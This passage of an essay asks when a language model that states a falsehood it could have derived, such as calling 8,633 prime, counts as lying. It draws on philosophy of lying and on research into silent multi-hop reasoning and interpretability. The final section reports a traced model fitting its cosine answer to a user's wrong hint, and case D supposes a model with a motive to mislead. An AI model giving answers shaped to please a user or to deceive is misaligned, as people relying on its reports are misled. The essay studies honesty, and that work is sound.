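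With no working, the model in case A answers "prime". By the test, it doesn't know that 8,633 is composite and even believes that it is prime. The answer is a sincere mistake, although one quick word may be weak evidence of a belief.

A small budget can give a different result. Suppose the model tries each prime in turn, uses about 20 tokens to write out each division, and replies that it can't tell if it runs out of room. With 100 tokens it can divide by 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11, which settles nothing about 8,633. The model then has no belief either way. But the result depends on what counts as small, as the following figures show for three composite numbers:

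| Working allowed | 8,631 (smallest factor 3) | 8,633 (smallest factor 89) | 6,340,427 (smallest factor 1,861) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens (5 divisions) | Composite | Can't tell | Can't tell |
| 1,000 tokens (50 divisions) | Composite | Composite | Can't tell |
| No limit | Composite | Composite | Composite |

With no limit, the model knew that 8,633 was composite when it said "prime". So a single reply may come from a model that believes the number is prime, has no view, or knows it is composite, depending only on *n*.

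One way to choose the budget, suggested by Duc's chess player, is to use the time that the situation allows. If the software forced the model to answer in a single word, the budget is zero. If the model could have written out its working and didn't, there is a case for a larger budget. But the larger budget measures what the model could have found out before it replied. The model had not done any of the divisions, and a chess player who moves after two seconds doesn't know what she would have seen in ten minutes.

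### Whether a model knows a theorem before proving it

The version without a limit looks worse for harder results than for 8,633, where it may look harmless because the calculation is so short. Suppose a model works on a famous conjecture for weeks and finally produces a formal proof, which the proof-checking program Lean accepts.

Suppose also that the model reached its proof by computation alone, with the same weights throughout and no new information from outside. If it would do so reliably, then by K^∃ it already knew before the run began that the conjecture was true. If it had said the day before that it didn't know, it would have been wrong about its own knowledge. This seems absurd, because nobody would have a reason to pay for weeks of computation if the model could simply report what it knew.

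Requiring a reliable rate of success might exclude the model in this case, but it would still admit a much cruder program. This program writes out every possible string of symbols in order of length and has Lean check whether each one is a proof of the conjecture. Because a formal proof exists in this story, the program would be certain to reach it eventually, though probably not within the lifetime of the universe. The program is only a few lines long and perfectly reliable, and with no limit on its working it would count as knowing every theorem that Lean can verify.

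So an unlimited budget doesn't give a believable account of knowledge, because it includes everything a reasoner could eventually establish. Soysal's phrase "in a position to know" describes this better, though even that seems too strong for the program that tries every string.

### Finding an answer and checking one

In case C, the model says that 8,633 is prime but, when asked, agrees that 89 × 97 = 8,633. Checking the product is quick: 89 × 100 is 8,900, and subtracting 3 × 89 = 267 leaves 8,633. Finding the factors by trying each prime in turn takes 24 divisions, and only the last, by 89, succeeds.

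The gap between multiplying and factoring widens quickly as the numbers grow. Multiplying two 300-digit numbers by the school method takes about 90,000 single-digit multiplications, which a computer can do almost instantly. Trial division on their product could take more divisions than there are atoms in the observable universe, because every two extra digits in the product multiply the number of primes to try by nearly ten. Much better methods exist, but no published method makes factoring such numbers practical on ordinary computers, and widely used forms of encryption rely on this.

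In computational complexity theory, the study of how much work problems require, a method counts as efficient if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input, such as its square. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that an efficient method can solve. The class NP contains those for which an efficient method can check a "yes" answer, given suitable evidence, such as a proposed factor. Most complexity theorists believe that NP is larger than P, which would mean that some answers are easy to check but not, in general, easy to find. If so, a reasoner with limited time will often be able to confirm things that it couldn't have discovered.

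Testing whether a number is prime is a different problem from finding its factors. By a theorem of Fermat's, if 8,633 were prime, dividing 2 to the power of 8,632 by 8,633 would leave a remainder of 1. It doesn't, so 8,633 is composite. Working out the remainder takes 13 squarings and a few doublings, dividing by 8,633 along the way to keep the numbers small, and doesn't reveal that the factors are 89 and 97. For 6,340,427, the same test needs 22 squarings, compared with 284 divisions. (A few composite numbers, such as 341, also pass the test, but mathematicians have efficient tests without this flaw.) So the budget a model needs to know that a number is composite depends on the method it uses, as one would expect from Halpern and colleagues' definition. Given the same 500 tokens, one model might work out that a number is composite and another might not, only because the first tried Fermat's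 test.

Soysal's threshold gives an odd result in case C. If asked whether 89 × 97 = 8,633, the model would say "yes" within a very small budget. By this test, it knew the equation before anyone asked but didn't know that 8,633 was composite, because answering that would take a much larger budget, and it in fact said "prime". Yet the second fact follows from the first in one trivial step. Worse, the test implies that anybody who can multiply already knows the correct factorisation of almost any moderately sized number, because they would quickly confirm it once they saw it.

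The problem is that the question supplies the factors, like giving someone the key to a coded message. Soysal makes the related point that a fact can be easy to reach from something a person knows, yet not easy for her to reach when she needs it, because what she knows may not occur to her. On this view, there is no contradiction in case C.

The crossword solver also confirms a word that she couldn't find, but she had learned to spell it years before. To test whether a model had likewise already stored the factorisation, one would have to ask for the factors without supplying them ("What are the factors of 8,633?") and give it no room to work them out by division. The reply "89 and 97" would then be much better evidence.

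### Whether the threshold is arbitrary

Soysal's threshold faces the same objection as Dennett's "swiftly", because no particular amount of work marks the boundary. If one tester allows a model 400 tokens and another allows 500, they may disagree about whether it knew that 8,633 was composite, and neither could point to a fact about knowledge that the other had missed.

Stalnaker concedes that there is "no very natural place to draw a line" between accessible and inaccessible information, but he doesn't think this matters much, because people use "know" differently in different situations and the line may move accordingly. Soysal adopts this reply and lets ε vary with the context. In a quiz with a two-second buzzer, someone who needs five seconds doesn't know the answer, although we would say she does if the question came up at dinner. Wolfgang Schwarz is less confident that a tidy theory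 is available. He thinks a realistic model should drop the assumption that all of an agent's information is instantly accessible, but suspects that the facts about access may depend on details of the agent's workings that can't be described simply in terms of beliefs.

Stalnaker's reply describes well how people talk, but it is less helpful for counting lies. If the meaning of "know" shifts with the tester's purposes, two testers who use different budgets can both be right about what the model "knew", even though one may record 38 lies and the other none. But whether a speaker lied seems to depend on her state of mind, not on the purposes of whoever judges her later. The relevant context could instead be the one in which the model spoke, with its actual deadline and stakes, but this brings back the difficulty that a model may not use all the time it has.

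The arbitrariness also affects some verdicts much more than others. By any sensible threshold, a model knows that 8,634 is composite and doesn't know that a famous conjecture is true weeks before it has a proof. For the cases in between, Duc's series of time-stamped notions has an advantage over a single ε. Soysal finds the series counterintuitive, since people seem to have one concept of knowledge rather than infinitely many, but a tester doesn't have to choose among the notions. She can report that a model gets 8,633 and similar numbers right 95% of the time with 500 tokens of working and 50% of the time with none, and readers can apply a stricter or looser standard to her figures.

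## What a speaker must believe in order to lie

A tester can measure how often a model correctly judges whether 8,633 is prime with a given amount of working, but she needs a definition of lying to count lies. Most definitions require the speaker to have a certain attitude to what she says, such as believing that it is false. Philosophers disagree about which attitude is required, and their answers affect whether a model lies when it calls 8,633 prime without doing the divisions.

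### The condition that does the work

Three of the four conditions in the traditional definition are easy to apply to a model's answer about 8,633. The speaker has to make a statement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that she can do this in Morse code or with a nod, but not by wearing a wig. She also has to address the person she lies to. Suppose two criminals think the FBI is tapping their phone, and one says "The pick-up is at midnight tomorrow" to mislead the agents. By this definition he isn't lying to the agents, because he is addressing the other criminal. A model that types "prime" in reply to a user's question meets both conditions.

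Some definitions of lying also require the speaker to intend the other person to believe the statement, though many philosophers have dropped this condition. Under it, a servant who tells an unwelcome visitor "Madam is not at home" isn't lying if he expects the visitor to understand only that it is a bad time to call. But a frightened witness who gives false testimony to protect himself still seems to lie, even if he has no hope of being believed. It is hard to say whether a language model intends anything, but the condition wouldn't separate honest answers from dishonest ones anyway, since honest speakers also want people to believe them.

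The remaining condition is that the speaker believes the statement to be false. Because of this condition, honest mistakes aren't lies, and a person can mislead someone without lying. For example, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week, and she replies that Valentino has been ill for the past two weeks. Mary isn't lying, because Valentino has been ill and she believes what she says, but her answer hides the fact that she went out with him the night before.

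In *What does it take to tell a lie?*, Viebahn reports wide agreement that a liar must assert something she disbelieves. He leaves open when someone counts as disbelieving a statement, which matters for a model that has never worked out whether 8,633 is prime.

### Speakers who are unsure

Thomas Carson has proposed requiring only that the speaker doesn't believe the statement to be true. Marsili, in *Lying and Insincerity*, tests this condition on the example of a politician, George, who announces that Iraq has weapons of mass destruction. In three versions of the example, George is certain that it has none, thinks that it probably has none, or has no idea. He plainly believes that his statement is false only in the first version, but he is insincere in all three by Carson's condition. Some philosophers would call the third version bullshit rather than a lie.

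Marsili's *Lying* gives the example of Currocchio, who is fairly confident that he put nutmeg in a curry but can't be sure, because he added a lot of random spices. When a guest with a mild nutmeg intolerance asks about it, he says there isn't any, because he can't be bothered to cook something else. Philosophers largely agree that this is a lie, even though Currocchio isn't certain that his statement is false. Carson considered requiring the speaker to think the statement at least probably false. But if "probably" means a 75% chance, it is hard to see why a speaker who puts the chance at 60% should not count as lying. Marsili therefore requires only that the speaker be more confident that the statement is false than that it is true.

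By Marsili's condition, a model could lie about whether 8,633 is prime without having found a factor. There are 110 primes between 8,000 and 9,000, and about 267 numbers in that range aren't divisible by 2, 3 or 5. So a model that has ruled out only those three factors should put the chance that 8,633 is prime at about 41%. If it made this estimate and then said the number was prime, it would be insincere by Marsili's condition. But a model that answers immediately may never have made the estimate, in which case the estimate, like the factors, is only something it could have worked out.

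### Whether a liar must know the truth

John Turri, Matthew Benton and Ben Holguín have argued that a liar must know her statement to be false. On the usual view knowledge includes belief, so this condition is stricter than the traditional one. It therefore doesn't help someone who wants to call the answer in case A a lie, even though "know" is easier to stretch than "believe" to cover what a speaker could work out.

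Turri starts from the claim that people may assert only what they know. Turri concludes that if lying is cheating at assertion, and cheating means knowingly breaking the rule, then a liar asserts what she knows to be false. Marsili replies that this doesn't follow, because a speaker also knowingly breaks the rule if she is aware that she doesn't know her statement to be true, as when she states a hunch as a fact. Marsili doesn't offer this as a definition of lying. It would be a broad one, since a model that sincerely believed 8,633 was prime would be lying if it said so while aware that it hadn't checked.

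Marsili's main objection to the knowledge account relies on pairs of speakers who seem equally guilty, though only one of them knows that what he says is false. Pinocchio owes a friend 15 liras and has 20 in a hidden pocket of his schoolbag, but he tells the friend he doesn't have 15 on him. His twin Bucocchio does the same, but Bucocchio's pocket has a hole and some of the money has fallen out. Even if 15 liras are still there, Bucocchio's belief that he has enough is true only by luck, so he doesn't know it. It would be strange to say that only Pinocchio lied.

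Holguín suggests that people whose minds work alike deserve some of the same criticism, whether or not both lied. Marsili answers that the twins do seem to deserve the same criticism, and adds a version in which their minds differ. Pinocchio becomes convinced at a séance that his late grandfather left everything to Auntie Sue. When she asks about the will, he tells her out of spite that it all went to charity. His twin, who learned the facts from a notary, tells her the same thing. Both lie, although Pinocchio's evidence is much worse than his twin's.

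These examples are persuasive, and they carry over to numbers. Someone whose horoscope has convinced her that 8,633 is composite, and who tells a rival that it is prime, is lying even though she doesn't know anything about the number. The model in case A, by contrast, has a reliable way of finding out whether the number is composite but no conviction that it is. If the first speaker is lying, then being well placed to know the truth isn't what makes someone a liar.

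### Judging a statement false

A person can also hold a belief while judging it to be false. Krstić (2025), in *Lying by Asserting What You Believe is True*, describes a man with a "transparent" delusion, who believes that he is Hitler and knows that he believes it, but judges that it can't be true because Hitler is dead. According to Krstić, the man never connects this judgment with his belief in a way that would make him give the belief up. Krstić thinks the man would be lying if he told people he was Hitler, because he judges the claim to be false, even though he confidently believes it. The example will be less convincing to anyone who doubts that delusions are beliefs.

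Pepp's *Truth Serum, Liar Serum, and Some Problems about Saying What You Think* uses an example that Timothy Chan and Guy Kahane adapted from Christopher Peacocke. A British professor has looked at the evidence and judged that foreign degrees are as good as British ones. But her hiring decisions and letters of recommendation show that deep down she believes British degrees are superior. In a newspaper interview, hoping to prevent funding cuts, she says that British universities are the best in the world. She seems to be lying, although in some sense she believes what she says.

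One could reply that the professor believes the statement is false as well as true, and so meets the traditional condition. Pepp answers that the professor would then also be untruthful if she told the newspaper what she had concluded from the evidence, which seems wrong. Pepp accepts that some readers will be more sure that lying requires disbelief than that the professor is lying. Chan and Kahane themselves argue in *The Trouble with Being Sincere* (2011) that the main alternatives to the belief account also face counterexamples.

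### Dissenting from a statement

The professor's case suggests replacing disbelief with what Pepp calls a disposition to dissent mentally. A speaker has this disposition if she would mentally reject her statement when considering whether it is true. The professor would reject hers, so the new condition correctly allows it to count as a lie.

The dispositional standard runs into trouble when a speaker doesn't realize that two names refer to the same object. Suppose Sue has never learned that "the morning star" and "the evening star" are both names for Venus, and she thinks only the morning star is a planet. Wanting to deceive John, she tells him that the evening star is a planet. She is clearly being untruthful. But if what she says is just that a certain object, Venus, is a planet, it isn't clear that she is disposed to reject it, because she accepts that the morning star is a planet.

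Pepp uses a character of Saul Kripke's to argue that we can't tell whether a speaker is being untruthful by asking whether she would reject the sentence she used. Peter thinks there are two men called Paderewski, a gifted musician and an unmusical politician, when in fact there is only one. Intending to deceive someone about the politician, he says "Paderewski is musically talented". He is being untruthful, yet he would accept or reject the same sentence depending on which man he took it to be about.

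Requiring Peter to actually dissent while he speaks doesn't help. He might truthfully say "Paderewski is talented" about the musician while thinking that the other Paderewski isn't. He would then be rejecting in thought the same sentence he is sincerely saying aloud.

Pepp's puzzles are about identity rather than calculation, but in both kinds of case a person can have information without connecting it to what she says. In another of Pepp's stories, Sue sees a man from behind on a bus with a bag of beach gear and thinks he is skipping work. He is her colleague Tom, who then goes to the office as usual. Suppose someone asks Sue whether Tom has skipped work, and she says no. She believes of the man on the bus that he has skipped work, and that man is Tom. But nobody would say she was lying, because she hasn't realized that the man was Tom.

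### Whether the belief has to be active

A speaker can lie without having the truth in mind as she speaks. Suppose Martin left university after one term but has told people for twenty years that he has a chemistry degree. A new colleague asks what he studied, and he says "I did a chemistry degree" while thinking about lunch. The unfinished degree doesn't cross his mind, but he is lying just as much as he was the first time. If lying required a conscious thought of the truth, people could stop lying by repeating a false claim until it no longer brought the truth to mind. Pepp also thinks that a speaker can be untruthful without consciously noticing that her statement is false.

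Martin's belief that he has no degree still affects how he would respond. If the colleague had studied at the same university, Martin would change the subject. Unnsteinsson (2023), in *How to Express Implicit Attitudes*, calls a belief "activated" when it is ready to influence behaviour. A driver's belief that green means go, for example, is activated while she is driving. This is close to Bartlett's proposal that occurrent states are active rather than conscious. In that sense, Martin may well have an occurrent belief about his degree while he thinks about soup.

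Joan tells a friend that she has never been to Ghent, and an hour later she remembers a school trip there. The memory came back unprompted, so it was presumably stored all along. If a stored memory is enough for belief, Joan believed her statement was false when she made it. She would then meet all four conditions of the traditional definition of lying, because she also made the statement to her friend and wanted her friend to believe it. But she obviously didn't lie. So either a memory she couldn't recall at the time doesn't count as a belief, or lying requires a belief that is active when the speaker speaks.

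Philosophers disagree about whether unconscious beliefs can determine if a speaker is sincere. According to a review of Andreas Stokke's *Lying and Insincerity* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Stokke holds that a speaker is insincere if her conscious beliefs contradict what she says, even if her unconscious beliefs support it. Stokke's "conscious" presumably covers beliefs the speaker can access as well as those she is currently thinking about, or Martin would count as sincere. Unnsteinsson argues that unconscious attitudes can matter too, and gives the example of a self-deceived man who believes deep down that he is bald but wouldn't admit it even to himself. Both views require the speaker to already have the belief.

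A model that had stored the factorisation but failed to retrieve it would be in Joan's position rather than Martin's, so even that version of case A doesn't look like a lie.

In a third kind of case, the speaker would see that her statement was false if she thought for a moment. For example, the shopkeeper tells a supplier that she can pay both her bills, but she hasn't added them up. She isn't lying, but she does seem disposed to dissent from what she said, because she would reject it if she considered whether it was true. One could avoid this result by counting only her instant reaction. But then the disposition to dissent would no longer cover things a speaker could work out, and the model in case A, whose instant reaction to 8,633 is "prime", wouldn't have the disposition.

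### Speakers who fail to draw an inference

Pepp describes someone in a similar position to the shopkeeper. An anxious host knows that his guest Isaac is a vegetarian and has worked hard to provide enough vegetarian food. When he notices that nobody is passing Isaac the steak, he worries that Isaac will feel left out and says, "Isaac might like some meat." He would reject this in a calmer moment, but he "doesn't perform the needed bit of reasoning". Pepp concludes that he is neither lying nor being untruthful. This is probably the closest example in the philosophical literature on lying to an underived falsehood. The host needed only one obvious inference to reach the truth, while the model in case A needed 24 divisions, so if he isn't lying, it is hard to see how the model could be.

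In a second version of the story, the host is still muddled and worried that Isaac hasn't had any meat. He sees that another guest has noticed and is uneasy, so he reassures her by whispering that Isaac doesn't want any. Pepp regards this as a white lie, even though the host would agree with the statement if he thought about it. So in both versions, whether the host lies doesn't depend on the conclusion he could have reached.

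Suppose a model that shared GPT-4's mistaken belief that 9,677 is composite told a user that it was prime, to mislead them. By the traditional definition, the model would be lying, like the prisoner in Sartre's story who accidentally tells the truth. But if a model knows everything it can work out, this one would know that its statement was true, and it would be hard to explain why the statement was a lie. So anyone who counts the ability to work out the truth as knowledge will find more lies in cases like A but may have to conclude that this model didn't lie.

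Pepp concedes that intuitions about the host will vary. She uses his case to argue that most definitions have the wrong structure, because they treat the speaker's belief and statement as separate items that happen to share content. She thinks lying requires a tight connection between a statement and the thinking that motivates it. The host's knowledge of Isaac's diet didn't shape his first remark, and Joan's memory of Ghent didn't shape hers.

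Pepp doesn't find a satisfactory definition of this connection. Requiring the speaker to believe that she is saying something false would rule out a case that Pepp considers a lie. In this case, a jewel thief wrongly thinks that the police have given her a truth serum that makes her true statements seem false to her. She tries to name the wrong hiding place and succeeds, but believes that she has probably given the right one away.

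Not all liars aim to say something false. Someone who lies to hide a friend's whereabouts does, but a guest who boasts that she got a PhD at the age of ten would be delighted if it were true. The model in case D is like the boaster, since it has a reason to convince people that 8,633 is prime, and its purpose would be served just as well if the number were prime. But the boaster is untruthful because she knows that she didn't get a PhD at ten, whereas the model hasn't found out whether 8,633 is prime.

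In *Lying and self-defeating prophecies*, Freitag (2024) mentions a missed inference in a footnote. His main example is a character called Prophet, who is about to announce that a certain combination won't win the lottery. She knows that if she says so, an enemy called Lottie will rig the draw to make it win. Freitag argues that Prophet lies if she makes the prediction, because she knows that it will be false if she makes it. In a variant, Prophet has a speech impediment and doesn't expect to get the words out, so she believes that Lottie won't interfere and that the combination will lose, as nearly all combinations do. If she manages to say so after all, Freitag thinks that she lies by asserting something she believes.

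The speaker in the footnote does not have this difficulty. She knows her prediction will be false if she makes it, and she knows she is making it, but she fails to infer that the combination will win. Freitag says she is "in a position to know" this without knowing or even believing it. He presents her as another speaker for whom the traditional definition might give the wrong result, so he apparently regards her as a liar. But he does not rest his argument on her case, because she may be irrational in failing to believe something that follows from her beliefs.

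Freitag's own definition requires the speaker to believe that her statement is false conditionally on her asserting it. He explains that if she added to her beliefs the information that she was asserting it, she would believe it to be false. This test gives no clear result for the speaker in the footnote. She already has that information, so adding it changes nothing, and she still hasn't concluded that her statement is false. If she revised her beliefs as a perfect reasoner would, she would draw that conclusion, and the prediction would be a lie. But a perfect reasoner would also know the factors of 8,633, so the model in case A would be lying too. One could allow the speaker a single obvious inference, but Freitag doesn't discuss how much reasoning the revision may include.

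Unlike the shopkeeper, this speaker looks like a liar, because she has already accepted that the words she is about to say will be false. The model in case A hasn't accepted anything like that about "8,633 is prime". Saying that a number is prime doesn't change whether it is, so for such statements Freitag's condition normally gives the same result as the traditional one.

### The verdicts on cases A to D

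The table below sorts the cases by the attitudes these definitions require, assuming that in A, C and D the model could have found the factors of 8,633 but hadn't when it answered. In A it has no motive to deceive, in C it accepts that 89 × 97 = 8,633 when asked, and in D it has a motive to deceive. In B it has just written down the factors.

| Attitude required of the speaker | Cases A, C and D | Case B |
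|---|---|---|
| Believes the statement false | No | Yes |
| Doesn't believe it true | Only if the model had no view or doubted it | Yes |
| More confident that it is false than true | Only if the model suspected that 8,633 was composite | Yes |
| Knows that it is false | No | Yes |
| Judges it false | No | Yes |
| Disposed to dissent from it | Depends on how long the model may think | Yes |
| Actually dissents from it | No | Yes |
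| Believes it false conditionally on asserting it | No | Yes |

The verdicts on B assume that the model hasn't lost track of its result. A, C and D get the same verdict because they differ only in motive or in what happens afterwards, and neither changes what the model had worked out when it said "prime". Case C would be different if the factorisation was already stored and influencing the answer. Case D would be different if the model avoided checking because it suspected the truth. Without that suspicion, its motive may make the answer worse, but the model still lacks the belief required for a lie. Whether wilful ignorance is as bad as lying is a separate moral question.

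A speaker who is merely able to factor 8,633 could be lying about it only if a disposition to dissent from the statement is enough for a lie. Pepp rejects that condition, and her description of it doesn't specify how much thinking "considering" a statement may involve. Freitag sets aside both the question of when a liar's disbelief has to occur and the case of a speaker who misses an inference.

Surveys could help, since most philosophers in this debate accept the judgments of ordinary speakers as evidence. Researchers have already asked people whether it is a lie to imply something false, or to say something insincere that turns out to be true. They could also ask about the shopkeeper and 8,633 examples, to see whether people are more likely to call something a lie when the missing reasoning is shorter.

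## What a language model has worked out by the time it answers

When we sorted the cases, we assumed that the model in case A hadn't found the factors of 8,633 when it said "prime". The only evidence for this is that it wrote no working. But a language model does a lot of computation that it never writes down, and a strong one could conceivably find 89 × 97 that way and still answer "prime". Researchers have begun to measure how much a model can work out without writing it down, and in a few cases they have traced the steps.

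### Three places where an answer might be

In case B, the factorisation is in the text, where anyone who can see the model's reasoning can read it.

The factorisation could also be in the model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute during a forward pass. Unlike the weights, activations vary with the text. The activations for "8,633" might represent the number's size, its last digit or perhaps the fact that 89 divides it. The model can still use activations from earlier tokens when it processes the next one, so a result it hasn't written down can remain available.

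Or the factorisation may be in neither place, and the model would produce it only in response to a different prompt, either by recalling it or by doing the divisions.

The written result is arguably occurrent. The model's later passes work from the text, much as a person doing long division works from the figures on the page, and we would normally say she has in mind a result she has just written down and is about to use. But a person doesn't know the answer on a note until he looks at it, and a model can process all of its earlier text without using a particular line, especially when the reasoning runs to thousands of tokens. So the text is good evidence of what the model had worked out when it wrote the line, but weaker evidence of what was active when it answered.

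Activations fit Bartlett's proposal that occurrent states are active ones, since they are what the model is computing at the time. But counting every activation as occurrent would include too much, because a single pass computes a vast quantity of numbers, many of which make little difference to the next word. It seems better to use a narrower standard, on which information is occurrent if the activations represent it and it is influencing, or ready to influence, what the model does. By this standard, the factors in case B are occurrent if the pass that produces the answer draws on them, whether it gets them from the text or from somewhere else.

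The weights are the weakest candidate for what a model has worked out by the time it answers. They shape every answer, but they encode the method of division even while the model is writing a poem. A number's factorisation stored during training could be a dispositional belief, but a stored method for finding it gives the model only a disposition to believe.

Some theoretical work removes the difference between having a method and having its result. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) define an honest system as one that accurately reports its beliefs, and they represent those beliefs as a causal model of the world. In their example, a system receives measurements of temperature, rain and wind and has to say whether the sun was shining. They note that one system might draw better conclusions than another from the same model of the world,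 for instance because it has more computing power, but they assume that every system makes optimal use of what it has. This assumption is reasonable for studying whether training can make a system report its best guess. But it brings back a form of logical omniscience, since such a system could never state a falsehood merely because it had not worked out what its beliefs imply.

### How much fits into a forward pass

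The number of layers limits how many steps a model can take in sequence before it writes a token. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* describes a measure of this limit that Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2026. The measure is the length of the longest chain of computation that doesn't pass through something people can interpret, such as a written token. In an ordinary model, information moves only upwards through the layers until the model writes a token, so this chain is about as long as one pass through the layers.

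The limit applies to steps that depend on each other, and the total amount of calculation can be much larger. Testing whether 8,633 is prime by trying each prime in turn takes 24 divisions, but no division depends on the result of another, so a model could in principle do many of them at the same time. Fermat's test needs only 13 squarings, but each one starts from the result of the one before. Fermat's test may therefore be harder to do in a single pass, even though it has fewer steps.

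A model can also calculate while it processes irrelevant text. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Ryan Greenblatt (2026) put filler, typically the numbers from 1 to 300, between the question and the answer. Filler carries no information about the problem, but the model runs every filler token through its layers, which lets it do more work in parallel but doesn't allow a longer chain of steps. In Greenblatt's earlier mathematics tests, filler raised Opus 4.5's score from 45% to 51%. Changing the prompt to call the numbers distractors made practically no difference, which suggests that the model wasn't just taking them as a cue to try harder.

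A tester who measures a model's budget in tokens has to say whether filler tokens count. A model that counts from 1 to 300 before answering "prime" has shown no working, but it has had more opportunity to find the number's factors than a model that answered at once.

### Facts that a model has to combine

Questions that need several facts in sequence show the limit more clearly than arithmetic does. A two-hop question, such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?", requires a model to recall that Tesla died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon. The model can't start on the second fact until it has the first, and a tester can ask about each fact separately to check that the model can recall both.

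A correct answer to a two-step question doesn't prove that the model worked through both steps, because the combined fact may have been in its training data or the model may have guessed. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), Balesni and colleagues addressed this by training models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts. The models couldn't combine two invented facts without writing out the step between them, but they sometimes could when one of the facts was real. It seems that a model can know two facts well enough to state each one but be unable to combine them silently, and that this depends partly on how it learned them.

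Greenblatt went back to real facts and tried to prevent models from succeeding by guessing or memorisation. The questions linked largely unrelated facts, such as the age at which someone died and the winner of a Nobel Prize, and each type of question had enough possible answers that always giving the most common one would score below 5%. GPT-4, from 2023, answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions and 3.9% of the three-hop questions correctly. Opus 4 scored 31% and 7%, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 60% and 34%. Every model scored at or near chance on four-hop questions.

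The best of these scores depend on filler. Without it, Gemini 3 Pro answered 46% of the two-hop questions and 18% of the three-hop ones correctly. Its results are also a little less certain than the others, because Google doesn't let users switch off its reasoning. Greenblatt prompted it to answer at once and marked an answer wrong whenever the service returned any reasoning with it, but there is a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned without the service returning that reasoning.

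A model's accuracy can drop sharply between two similar questions. Opus 4.5 was right in all 128 attempts when asked for the sum of uranium's atomic number and the age at which the mathematician Euler died. It was wrong in all 128 when asked to name the element whose atomic number equals Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. The second sum is easier, since one of the numbers is 6, but the model then has to convert the result into an element's name. On larger sets of questions like these, it got 85.7% of the sums right but named the correct element only 7.3% of the time.

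These wrong answers are almost pure examples of underived falsehoods. Opus 4.5 could surely have said how old Euler was, how many faces a cube has and which element has a given number, but it couldn't combine these facts without writing out the steps. This is closer to the case of Pepp's host, who missed one obvious inference, than to the case of factoring a number that takes 24 divisions.

Models seem to struggle with multi-hop questions partly because they have to retrieve the facts from their weights. When Greenblatt put tables of the relevant facts into the prompt and repeated them along with the question, Opus 4.5 answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly, and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. It only had to look up each entry in the tables. When the facts are in its weights, a model may find the first one too late in the forward pass to look up the second.

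Newer models have moved the limit a long way. Rohan Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, compared two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol, on 24 prompts, running each at least 20 times with instructions to answer on the first token. OpenAI's software reported no reasoning tokens on any of the 540 runs per model. Astra never did worse than Sol. In one group of questions, the models had to name the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. They had to find the inventor through the airport that bears his name, the airport through the capital it serves, and the capital through the river it stands on. Subramani shortened the chain by supplying more of it:

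| What the question supplied | Runs per model | GPT-6 Astra correct | GPT-5.6 Sol correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| That the river flows through Einstein's birth city | 20 | 20% | 0% |
| That the river flows through Ulm | 50 | 62% | 4% |
| That the river is the Danube | 50 | 70% | 0% |
| That the capital is Belgrade | 20 | 100% | 30% |

Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol's at two or three. These estimates come from small samples of hand-picked questions, and a model might skip some of the steps. But Subramani made up many of the questions, so Astra is unlikely to have seen them in training, and its failures on the longest chains suggest that it wasn't reasoning in secret.

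Astra is a looped model, meaning it sends its results back through the same layers before it produces a token. OpenAI attributes the improvement to the model's greater intelligence. Subramani suspects the loop caused it, even though Astra's opaque serial depth is apparently within a factor of two of GPT-4's. A second pass would give the model another chance to look up a fact whose layer it had already passed, and the loop can carry far more information back to the early layers than a single written word could. This explanation fits the results with tables in the prompt, but nobody has established that the loop is the cause.

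A different measure shows a similar jump. Testers estimate how long a person would need for the longest mathematics problems that a model can solve without writing anything. Subramani mentions early indications of 30 minutes for Astra, compared with two or three minutes for earlier models. The figure had been doubling about once a year, so this would be more than three doublings at once. Yet Astra still fails questions that a person with the relevant facts could answer in under two minutes, and it failed all 20 attempts at a cipher puzzle. The amount of reasoning a model can do silently varies with the kind of problem, so a result for one kind is a poor guide to another.

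By late 2026, a lack of written working is much weaker evidence that a model hadn't worked something out than it was in 2023. In case A, the model's wrong answer is better evidence, because we would expect a model that had silently found the factors, and had no motive to hide them, to say "composite".

### What traces of single sums show

To find out whether a model took a particular step, researchers have to look at its activations. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, now an old model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They replaced parts of the model with a network whose components are easier to interpret, and traced which components influenced which others on the way to an answer. They then tested their findings by suppressing or altering the corresponding activity in the original model.

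Researchers traced how a language model answered a two-hop question, which asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model activated components for Texas before it answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas activity with activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The answer therefore depended on an intermediate step that the model never wrote. If language models have occurrent states, the Texas activity is one of them.

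The trace of 36 + 59 is less straightforward because it has two parallel paths. One path estimates the total at roughly 92, and the other uses the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the total ends in 5. Only one number near 92 ends in 5, so the two results together give 95. Partway through the pass, the model has everything it needs to work out the answer but hasn't yet done so, like Stalnaker's odd-and-even machine before anyone adds the third component. Even within a single pass, then, what the model has worked out can differ from what follows from it.

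The path for final digits seems to do more than recall a memorised answer to one sum. The components for numbers ending in 6 and 9 also became active in texts with no explicit addition, such as a journal citation in which the year of publication follows from the volume number.

The traces show three ways the model arrived at a number in the cosine problem. In an easy version, it had to take the square root of 0.64, multiply it by 5 and round down, and the researchers could see it working out the root. In a harder version, which started from the cosine of 23,423, they found no sign of a calculation behind its answer. In the third version, the user added that he had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model then gave the cosine as 0.8, and the trace showed that it had started from the user's 4 and chosen a value that would give 4 when multiplied by 5. The cosine is about 0.755, which gives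 3 when multiplied by 5 and rounded down.

The last trace is more informative than the second. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so they could have missed a calculation when they found none. In the version with the hint, though, they traced the number to the user's answer, which was active in the model and influenced the result. The true cosine apparently played no part. Similar evidence would help with case E, where the model may also have started from the answer it was supposed to reach.

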